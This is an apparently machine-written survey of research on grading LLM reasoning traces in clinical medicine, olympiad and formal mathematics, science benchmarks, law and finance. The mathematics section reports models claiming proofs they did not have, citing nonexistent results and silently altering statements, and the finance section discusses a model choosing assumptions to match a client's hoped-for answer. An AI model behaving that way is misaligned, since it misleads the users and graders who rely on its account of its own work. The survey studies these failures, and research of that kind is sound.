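The R-IDEA scale, from medical education, scores a clinical note out of 10 for its summary of the problem, list of possible diagnoses, explanation and discussion of alternatives. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, used it to grade OpenAI's o1-preview on 20 teaching cases, each presented in four stages. The model got a perfect score on 78 of 80 responses. In an earlier study of the same cases, GPT-4 got one on 47 of 80, fully qualified doctors on 28 of 80 and doctors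 in training on 16 of 72.

The raters graded the final reply because OpenAI hides the raw trace. The preprint *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) explains that the prompt asked for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, which are most of what the R-IDEA scale rewards. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* notes that R-IDEA measures how well someone writes their reasoning down, so a doctor who thinks clearly but writes a short note will lose points.

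Another result from the same cases supports this reading. Brodeur and colleagues measured what share of the diagnoses that would be dangerous to miss appeared in each first list. The median for o1-preview was 92%, not significantly higher than for GPT-4 or either group of doctors. The model had a large lead in written presentation but no clear lead on this measure, although with only 18 cases, the test could have missed a moderate difference.

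The two raters gave the same R-IDEA score to 79 of the 80 responses. High agreement can be misleading when nearly every response gets the same mark, so researchers also report kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

When Brodeur and colleagues had doctors rate o1-preview's choice of the next test, the doctors agreed 87% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.26. For the R-IDEA scores, kappa was 0.89. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when raters approve most suggestions. If two doctors each approve 90% of a model's suggested tests, they would agree on 82% of them by chance, so an observed agreement of 87% gives a kappa of 0.28.

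The researchers also compared o1, the full version of the model, with two experienced doctors on 76 real emergency patients. Two other doctors rated the lists of diagnoses without knowing who had written them. At the first assessment, when the least information was available, o1 listed the correct diagnosis or a very close one in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two doctors. On admission to hospital, the figures were 82%, 79% and 70%. This is strong evidence about the model's conclusions, but the raters did not grade the reasoning behind them.

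### What rubrics leave out

*A rubric landscape* found no single instrument that covers clinical reasoning over a patient's whole record. Most instruments do not test whether a model accounts for a later result that has replaced an earlier one, or whether it maintains the right degree of uncertainty. In one study the survey describes, models summarising clinical documents preserved the original level of diagnostic uncertainty less than half the time. They stated possible findings as definite and made definite findings vague.

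Rubrics that count every item equally can also hide dangerous gaps. The survey reports that Ismail and colleagues wrote 184 weighted criteria for five difficult scenarios. The models met 80–90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32–42% of those essential for safety, and no model met more than half of these essential criteria at all. A trace on the warfarin question could explain the drug interaction well but never mention checking the patient for bleeding.

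### Automated judges

Zhou, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models*, tested how well a language model can replace expert graders. Medical experts wrote step-by-step solutions to 500 hard questions, and 12 models answered the same questions with a written rationale. The graders read these rationales, which the models wrote on request, and not the hidden traces of models such as OpenAI's o3. The score for each was:

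reasoning score = (necessary steps that the rationale covers) / (necessary steps)

When the judge, GPT-4o-mini, had no expert solution, it gave every model an average of 0.82 to 0.91, and its scores barely correlated with the experts' (0.01 to 0.27). With the expert solution, the correlations rose to between 0.68 and 0.87. A language model can therefore check a rationale against an expert solution fairly well, but it judges medical reasoning poorly without one. The judge took 52 minutes to do work that took the experts about 62 hours.

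Even with a reference, the judge mistakenly gave credit for a correct idea that the model had considered and then rejected. Raw traces contain many abandoned ideas, so automated scores may make them look more complete than they are. Judges can also be inconsistent. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that an automated grader's results changed between runs on identical responses.

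### Reading DeepSeek-R1's raw traces

Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar (2025), in *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, read raw traces from DeepSeek-R1. They gave the model 100 randomly chosen MedQA questions and told it to reply with only a letter. It answered 93 correctly. In a larger test, He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, measured 89.5% accuracy on 1,000 MedQA questions but graded only the answers.

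A practising medical professional on Moëll's team reviewed the traces, and the detailed analysis covers the seven wrong answers. In five of them, the trace correctly identified the disease, drug reaction or enzyme and then went wrong at a later step:

- A man's leg was in danger because of a blocked artery. The trace recognised the emergency but went straight to surgery, skipping the blood thinner heparin, which should come first.
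- A five-week-old had a blood vessel near the heart that had failed to close. The trace wrongly ruled out drug treatment because of the baby's age and chose surgery.
- A woman had a skin disease called porphyria cutanea tarda. The trace rejected the standard treatment, removing blood, because her iron level was normal.
- A woman's cholesterol drug was making her flush. The trace chose to replace the drug instead of treating the flushing.
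- A question about enzymes described hexokinase. The trace named it correctly but got its maximum speed wrong.

In a sixth case, about a vomiting newborn, the trace reached the right answer but the reply gave a different letter. Moëll and colleagues conclude that clinicians should see both the trace and the answer. Seeing both would have helped in this case, but the mismatch happened only once in 100 questions.

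They classified two of the errors as misapplied protocols and gave the other five a category each, such as overinterpreting a laboratory value or "anchoring bias" (fixing on a first impression). They acknowledge that applying such human terms to a model is speculative. The labels are also questionable for other reasons. They label the newborn case as anchoring on the wrong diagnosis but write elsewhere that the model reasoned correctly, and one summary of the enzyme case repeats the model's mistake. Because there was only one clinical reviewer and no measure of agreement, the categories are best treated as examples.

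Traces for wrong answers averaged 8,118 characters, compared with 3,648 for right answers. Moëll and colleagues suggest 5,000 characters as a practical threshold for confidence, but that figure comes from the same 100 questions, only seven of which R1 got wrong. A long trace would also be a weak sign of error. If the lengths were roughly normally distributed, about 24 right answers and 5 wrong ones would be above the threshold, so about five out of six long traces would still end in a right answer.

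### True steps and poor decisions

MedR-Bench, introduced in *Quantifying the Reasoning Abilities of LLMs on Real-world Clinical Cases* (Qiu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is much larger, with patient cases drawn from 1,453 published case reports. GPT-4o converted the reports into cases, each with reference reasoning taken from the report's discussion. It also judged each model's reasoning by splitting it into steps and setting aside those that only repeated something. Two of the benchmark's scores concern soundness. Factuality is the share of the remaining steps that agree with medical sources found online, and completeness is the share of the reference steps that appear in the model's reasoning.

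The main results for five models grade an explanation in the final reply. For DeepSeek-R1, Qiu and colleagues also graded the raw trace:

| Task for DeepSeek-R1 | Factuality: reply / trace | Completeness: reply / trace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing tests | 96.8% / 95.4% | not measured | Requested 43.6% of the tests in the report |
| Diagnosis after one round of choosing tests | 87.2% / 85.9% | 54.9% / 67.6% | 71.8% correct |
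| Diagnosis with all test results | 95.0% / 96.3% | 78.3% / 90.8% | 89.8% correct |
| Treatment plan | 94.6% / 95.9% | 68.1% / 80.5% | 30.5% correct |

The trace included more of the reference steps than the reply did, so a doctor who reads only the reply will probably miss some relevant reasoning. Part of the gap may come from the judge crediting ideas that the model later rejected in the trace.

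Factuality was a poor guide to the quality of the decision. It was about 95% for both diagnosis with full results and treatment, yet nearly 90% of the diagnoses were right and only 31% of the treatment plans. Strict marking explains some of this difference. A patient may have several defensible treatments, and human checkers agreed with only 84% of GPT-4o's verdicts on treatment. They agreed with 99% of its factuality judgments, but a sample of 100 steps would contain only about five false ones, too few to show how well GPT-4o catches them.

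A step can also be true in general but wrong for the patient. *Systematic evaluation of the DeepSeek large language model for clinical diagnostic reasoning* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026, *PLOS ONE*) describes a two-year-old who had inhaled an object. The model placed it in the right lung, explaining that the right airway is wider and more vertical, so objects usually end up there. The general claim is correct, but the child was wheezing on the left. A judge that checks each statement against a textbook could miss the error.

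Wang and colleagues gave DeepSeek 29 cases from the Merck Manual, a standard medical reference. It scored 97.7% on final diagnoses but 73.0% on listing the possible diagnoses at the start. One rater compared the responses with the manual's answers. In their methods, Wang and colleagues do not mention grading the raw trace, and they identify the model only by its February 2025 release date, without stating whether it was reasoning-trained. *A rubric landscape* reports the same weakness in Rao and colleagues' study of 21 models, in which models tended to settle on one diagnosis while others were still plausible.

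Real records are harder than textbook cases. In *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-R1 correctly diagnosed 30 of 47 patients (64%) from their admission notes at Chinese hospitals. The sample is small, but even the top of a reasonable uncertainty range, about 76%, is well below R1's exam scores.

### Harder questions

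The strongest models have little room to improve on MedQA, and *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* criticises the quality and completeness of its questions. MedXpertQA is a harder set of specialist-level exam questions. Humanity's Last Exam includes medical questions that experts wrote to be difficult for AI models, but its answer keys have known errors. MedXpertQA and Humanity's Last Exam measure only whether the answer is right.

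Some of the 500 questions used by Zhou and colleagues come from these two sets. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, had the highest accuracy, at 69.2%. Current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra may well do much better.

HealthBench, from OpenAI, comes closer to testing reasoning. Doctors wrote weighted criteria for conversations about health, which cover accuracy, completeness and communication and deduct points for harmful content. But the criteria apply only to the reply, so a high score doesn't show whether the reasoning trace was sound, even though it shows that the advice was good by the doctors' standards.

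### Separating reasoning from recognition

In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", and accuracy fell. This doesn't show that the models were unable to reason. In the warfarin question, the change would remove C, and a model could still rule out A, B and D, as the trace does in steps 2 and 3. But to choose the new option, it would have to be confident enough to reject every specific diagnosis listed, which makes the question harder even for a model that reasons. Reading the traces would help to separate these explanations, since they would show whether the model had tried to eliminate the other options.

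Script concordance tests measure how new facts should shift a judgement. Suppose a doctor suspects that the antibiotic caused the high INR, then learns that the patient has also been taking too much warfarin by mistake. The test asks how this changes the suspicion, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). There is no single correct answer, so the usual scoring relies on a panel of experts:

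credit = (panel members who gave this answer) / (panel members who gave the most common answer)

If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0, then an answer of −1 earns full credit, −2 earns half and 0 earns a sixth.

McCoy and colleagues tested ten models on 750 such questions in 2025. According to *A rubric landscape*, even the reasoning-trained models scored substantially lower than they did on ordinary exams. They chose −2 and +2 too often and seldom answered that a fact made no difference. The survey suggests that training models to reason may encourage them to commit to an answer too early. To establish that, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after the training, because scores on the two kinds of test are not on the same scale.

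Brodeur and colleagues tested a related skill, estimating the probability of a disease before and after a test result. On five cases, o1-preview did slightly better than GPT-4 overall, and its estimates varied much less than those of 553 doctors and other practitioners. It was clearly better than both GPT-4 and the practitioners on a case of possible heart disease. Models may handle numerical probabilities better than the concordance results suggest, but five cases is a small sample.

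### What a doctor can infer from a trace

How much a sound trace should reassure a doctor depends on how often right and wrong answers come with sound traces. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and a doctor reviews every trace:

| Doctor's view of the trace | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 72 | 4 |
| Flawed | 18 | 6 |

In this invented example, the doctor knows before reading a trace that 90% of the answers are right. The figure is 95% for answers with a sound trace and 75% for those with a flawed one. Reading the trace therefore helps the doctor judge an answer, but most answers with a flawed trace are still correct.

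The studies above do not report these four numbers for any model. Zhou and colleagues give examples of right answers from flawed reasoning and of wrong answers from partly correct reasoning, but no rates. In their data, the experts' reasoning scores had an average correlation of 0.44 with correct answers, so they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in correctness. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, had the best reasoning score of the 12 models but got 38.4% of the questions right. Such a model may score well because it gains points for covering the necessary steps and loses none for false ones.

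The MedR-Bench figures suggest roughly how often flawed reasoning could accompany a right answer. If a reply has ten steps, each with a 95% chance of being true, about 40% of replies will contain at least one false step. Only about 10% of R1's diagnoses were wrong when it had all the test results, so at least 30% of its replies would combine a false step with a right diagnosis. The true share is probably lower, because false steps tend to cluster in the same replies.

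Whether reading traces improves doctors' decisions is a separate question from whether the traces are sound. Brodeur and colleagues cite two earlier experiments in which doctors worked with GPT-4 or with ordinary resources such as the internet. On diagnosis, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On decisions about treatment and care, doctors scored 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. The doctors evidently didn't use much of what the model got right on diagnosis. But GPT-4 was not reasoning-trained, so these experiments show only that access to a good model doesn't guarantee better decisions.

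A trace might have persuaded more of those doctors to accept correct diagnoses, but it might equally have persuaded them to accept wrong ones, and none of these studies measured either effect. An experiment could measure both by randomly assigning doctors to see the answer alone or with its trace, and by including cases in which the model is wrong. The patient with the blocked artery would be a good case to include because most of that trace is correct and it conveys the urgency well, so a doctor in a hurry could easily follow it to surgery without giving heparin first.

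## Science, mathematics, law and finance

How much a reader can learn from written reasoning depends on the field as well as the model. A doctor can spot that heparin is missing only by knowing the usual treatment for a blocked artery. A mathematician can check many steps of a proof from the page alone, by seeing whether each line follows from the earlier ones. In law, two competent readers may disagree about whether a step is right, and in finance a step may be a forecast that nobody can check for years.

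### Grading proofs line by line

Most mathematics tests check only the final answer. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) graded full proofs instead. They gave 11 reasoning-trained models the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a competition for secondary-school students. Two experts marked each solution out of 7. Most of the models scored less than 5%. The best, an updated DeepSeek-R1 released after the problems became public, scored 30%.

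The models almost always wrote that they had solved the problem. Some called a crucial step trivial, or extended a pattern from a few small cases to all numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited results that don't exist. In one solution, the model QwQ correctly found that all even numbers met the conditions, then put only "2" in the answer box. Petrov and colleagues blame training that rewards a single boxed answer, as DeepSeek-R1's did.

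Many olympiad problems require only a proof, so these marks don't measure how often a right answer comes with an invalid argument. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured this on 112 problems with final answers. Experts read the argument whenever the answer was right. Requiring a valid argument lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, although the two models had similar scores for final answers.

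The experts graded 5,062 proofs in all, about a tenth of them twice, and agreed on 90.4% of those. If each expert independently makes a mistake with probability p, then:

0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives an error rate of about 5% per expert. The true rate could be higher, because two experts may well miss the same subtle gap.

Other studies support the general finding. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), 66 of 996 correct answers (6.6%) came with reasoning that scored very low on an automatic measure. Some of this reasoning may have been valid but unusual, since the human graders who validated the measure gave points for covering the steps of a standard solution. In *IMProofBench* (2025), which uses research-level problems, 40 questions had both a final answer and a proof. Scores for the final answers had a correlation of 0.51 with experts' marks for the proofs, so they explained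 only about a quarter of the variation in those marks.

### What changed by 2026

The 2025 scores are badly out of date. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. Progress was uneven, as Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 47% on the same exam. The official graders of the 2025 Putnam gave 86% to a system built on DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which would have placed it among the top three human competitors. Arcuschin and colleagues had found illogical shortcuts in correct solutions to earlier Putnam problems.

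Some models have also become more candid about failure. *The Open Proof Corpus* contains more than 1,700 incorrect solutions, and the models admitted failure in only 114 of them. A newer test has models try to prove statements that recent research has shown to be false. In August 2026, GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. It identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not prove the statement in the other 91.

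Google's Gemini 4 Argon did much worse. The test gives three points for identifying the false statement, two for admitting failure, one for proving a different statement without saying so, and none for claiming to have proved the original. A model that always admitted failure would score 67%, but Argon scored 40% to 54% on the three monthly editions from August to October. It must therefore have claimed false proofs or changed the statement without saying so in a substantial share of its responses.

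Experts still take a long time to check a proof written in ordinary language, and replacing them with models has had mixed results. In 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini gave QwQ's olympiad solutions an average total of 23.8 out of 42, while Petrov's experts gave them 1.2. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) describes a typical mistake by an automatic grader, which gave too much credit to an elaborate argument with impressive technical vocabulary without checking the conditions it depended on.

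In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions and had 20 models mark the results. They measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts larger disagreements more heavily. Two human experts reached 0.76, which was higher than any model's agreement with the correct marks. The experts gave exactly the same mark only 58% of the time, so olympiad proofs are also hard for people to grade.

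*Beyond Benchmarks* reports a more encouraging result for the 2026 USAMO, where marks from a jury of three models were nearly identical to the final marks after human review. But the agreement was close partly because the reviewers had read the jury's explanations and, on the two geometry problems, assumed that the jury had found every mistake.

It takes less work to check whether steps contradict each other. In *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs*, Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2026) used a program to look for contradictions between each sentence and the next. Across 28 combinations of models and tests, they found no significant correlation between accuracy and this kind of coherence. With so few data points they could have missed a moderate correlation, but the result gives readers no reason to trust an answer because its steps are consistent.

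### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematicians can avoid the problem of grading by writing proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step against the rules of logic. If a proof passes, the statement is true regardless of who or what wrote the proof, even if the accompanying reasoning trace is misleading.

People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. For the Lean problems in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a researcher compared each formal statement with the claim in the original paper, and a separate tool prevented the models from changing the statement. Formal proofs are also harder to produce. In September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47% of these research-level statements and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 36%, although Sol got about 90% or more on research questions that needed only a final answer.

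A recent example is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026), from the news site Understanding AI, reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's model Claude on 20 November 2026. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long to check by reading. After several independent computer checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

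A finished proof differs from a reasoning trace because it leaves out failed attempts and may present the ideas in a different order from the one in which the model found them. Olympiad graders also ignore the search for a proof. Under the marking instructions in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), a complete and correct solution receives full marks even if it includes earlier failed attempts, and Petrov's graders never saw the models' raw traces. All of these results therefore concern what a model can produce, and even a perfect proof is no evidence that the trace behind it accurately describes how the model found it.

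### Science questions and their answer keys

Two tests dominate evaluations of scientific reasoning. GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, which experts wrote so that skilled people from other fields would usually get them wrong, even with internet access. It is no longer very hard for the best models, since GPT-6 Astra got 89% without writing out any steps. Humanity's Last Exam is harder and has 2,500 questions from many fields. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second on HLE-Diamond, apparently a selection from that exam.

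Some of the exam's official answers are wrong or disputed. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions conflicted with published research. The exam's organisers later estimated about 18% for a similar set of questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, an artificial element of which scientists had made only a few atoms, so a careful argument for radon would be marked wrong.

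Physics has the same problem. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the official answers incorrect or physically flawed. If that share held for a whole test, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 84%, and could score higher only by reproducing some of the mistakes. Nwadike and colleagues note that correcting such errors can change the ranking of models.

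Yeadon and colleagues corrected the answers they used, then had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write numbered solutions to 79 questions. Physicists and AI reviewers looked for the first false step in each. The results provide the four numbers that a reader needs in order to know what a flawed solution implies:

| Written solution | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
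| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

About two thirds of all answers were right, compared with 22% of those whose solutions contained a false step. The zero is less impressive than it looks, because a wrong answer nearly always involves a false claim and the reviewers knew the correct answers.

Of the 24 solutions that reached a right answer despite a false step, 22 had a valid argument for the answer. In eight of these, the model made the error while exploring an idea or repaired it later. In the other 14, the error was in a side remark or was too small to affect the result. The remaining two solutions had no valid argument. One was for a question about a mute attached to a violin's bridge, where part of the answer was whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, but amplitude is a different quantity. The answer was right because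 the mute adds mass, which lowers the frequency.

Finding such errors is hard even for specialists. In 79% of cases, the physicists and the AI reviewers agreed on whether a solution contained an error. When both found an error, they named the same step only about half the time.

### How a wrong key distorts the reading of a trace

Graders can often see the official answer when they judge the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues tested how this affects AI graders by keeping each solution the same and changing only the answer described as correct.

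Giving graders the correct answer helped them notice that something was wrong when the solution ended in a different answer. It gave no detectable help when the solution reached the correct answer through a false step. A grader that only compared the final answers would have scored higher than the average grader that had both the reasoning and the correct answer.

The researchers then gave the graders a false key that matched the solution's own wrong answer. The share of flawed solutions that the graders flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true key and 39 points lower than with no key. The false key also affected better graders. Anthropic's Fable 5 flagged 83% of these solutions without a key and 19% with the false one.

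Wrong keys also led the graders to report errors that weren't there. When the researchers paired a sound solution with a wrong key, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the grader blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning, not the conclusion. A scientist reading such a report would see a specific criticism of a correct step, with no sign that it came from a mistake in the key.

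The experiment used AI graders, and people may respond differently. Still, it makes sense to judge whether a trace is sound before looking up the answer.

### Law

A legal conclusion is often less certain than a physical quantity, so the argument matters more. *LEXam* (2025) draws its questions from 340 exams in Swiss, European and international law, in English and German. It notes that earlier legal tests mostly graded the conclusion, and it is designed to assess the steps as well. Its open questions ask for the full analysis a law student would write. According to *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026), the exams come with reference answers but no step-by-step reasoning to compare against.

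Legal reasoning is harder to grade because several arguments may be acceptable. *GradeLegal* (2026), which tests 27 models as graders of 87 German students' case solutions, points out that different coherent lines of reasoning can lead to the same conclusion. A mathematician can verify an unfamiliar proof by checking its steps, but a legal grader has to decide whether a court would accept an unfamiliar argument. A grader who relies on a reference answer may mark such an argument down merely because it is different.

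A lawyer can catch an invented court case by looking it up, but catching a real case that doesn't support the argument takes much longer because someone has to read it. Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, asked models specific questions about real US federal cases and found that GPT-4 gave false information 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Those models were not reasoning-trained and had no access to a legal database, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

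The other is a missed issue. Suppose a client asks whether a supplier is liable for a late delivery, and the trace correctly shows that the supplier broke the contract but overlooks that the deadline for suing has passed. Every step may be true and the advice still useless. Checking each sentence won't reveal the omission. To catch it, a lawyer has to know what a complete analysis would include, and a client without a lawyer lacks that knowledge.

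### Finance

Financial reasoning often combines arithmetic that anyone can check with assumptions that nobody can. A common formula values a share from next year's dividend D, the return r that investors require and the rate g at which the dividend will grow:

value = D / (r − g)

A share with a dividend of $5, a required return of 8% and growth of 3% is worth $100, or $125 if growth is 4%. Both calculations are correct, and a trace could contain a plausible reason for either growth rate.

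An undisclosed influence could also affect the choice of growth rate. If the client mentions hoping for a value of $125, a model could choose 4% to reach it, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a cosine of 0.8 to match the user's answer. An analyst could test for this by asking again without the client's figure. Professional exam questions often state the growth rate. A good score on those questions shows that the model can apply the formula, but not that it can choose sensible assumptions.

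### How sure a trace sounds

When readers can't check a step themselves, they may go by how confident it sounds. Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, tested whether the confidence in a trace's wording matches the model's own. Another language model rated how decisive each step sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers then estimated the model's underlying confidence in three ways:

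- Token probabilities: how strongly the model favoured particular words as it wrote the step.
- Internal activity: a measure that combines those probabilities with the model's activations and carries doubt forward from earlier steps.
- Resampling: how often the model wrote something consistent with the step when it continued ten times from the same point.

With D for decisiveness and C for estimated confidence, the score for a trace is:

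score = 1 − average of |D − C| over its steps

Suppose step 4 of the warfarin trace sounds almost certain, with a decisiveness of 0.95, but only six of ten new continuations are consistent with its claim that the antibiotic slows warfarin's breakdown. The confidence by resampling is then 0.6, and the step scores 0.65.

The table shows average results on the legal questions in LegalBench and on Humanity's Last Exam for QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

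| Model and test | Accuracy | Decisiveness | Confidence: token probabilities | Confidence: internal activity | Confidence: resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled R1, law | 76% | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Distilled R1, Last Exam | 6% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| QwQ-32B, law | 82% | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| QwQ-32B, Last Exam | 11% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

The distilled model sounded just as sure on the exam, where it was nearly always wrong, as on the legal questions. QwQ sounded somewhat less sure on the exam. Whether this caution was faithful depends on how QwQ's confidence is estimated, since it was lower on the exam according to token probabilities and resampling but higher according to the model's internal activity.

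Overall scores on these two tests ranged from 0.65 to 0.79, which Gani and colleagues call moderate. The figures are hard to interpret because decisiveness and confidence have no common unit. For example, the researchers fitted token probabilities onto a scale from 0 to 1 by dividing the raw value by 8 and capping the result at 1, and another divisor would have given different scores. Correlations avoid much of this problem, but they depend just as heavily on how confidence is estimated. Across traces, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with confidence from token probabilities and at only 0.10 with confidence from resampling.

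Training on reasoning traces can make a model sound more doubtful without making it less confident. Gani and colleagues compared an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a version trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces. On graduate-level science questions, decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while confidence estimated from internal activity rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The new version had apparently learned by imitation to hesitate and correct itself as R1 does, so the result may not apply to models that develop this habit through reinforcement learning. Instructions to express confidence faithfully barely changed the reasoning-trained models' scores.

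Lawyers and scientists may care more about whether cautious wording goes with wrong answers than about whether it matches the model's internal state. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, had better results on this measure. It got 13 of the research-level mathematics questions of August 2026 wrong and presented all 13 answers as guesses.
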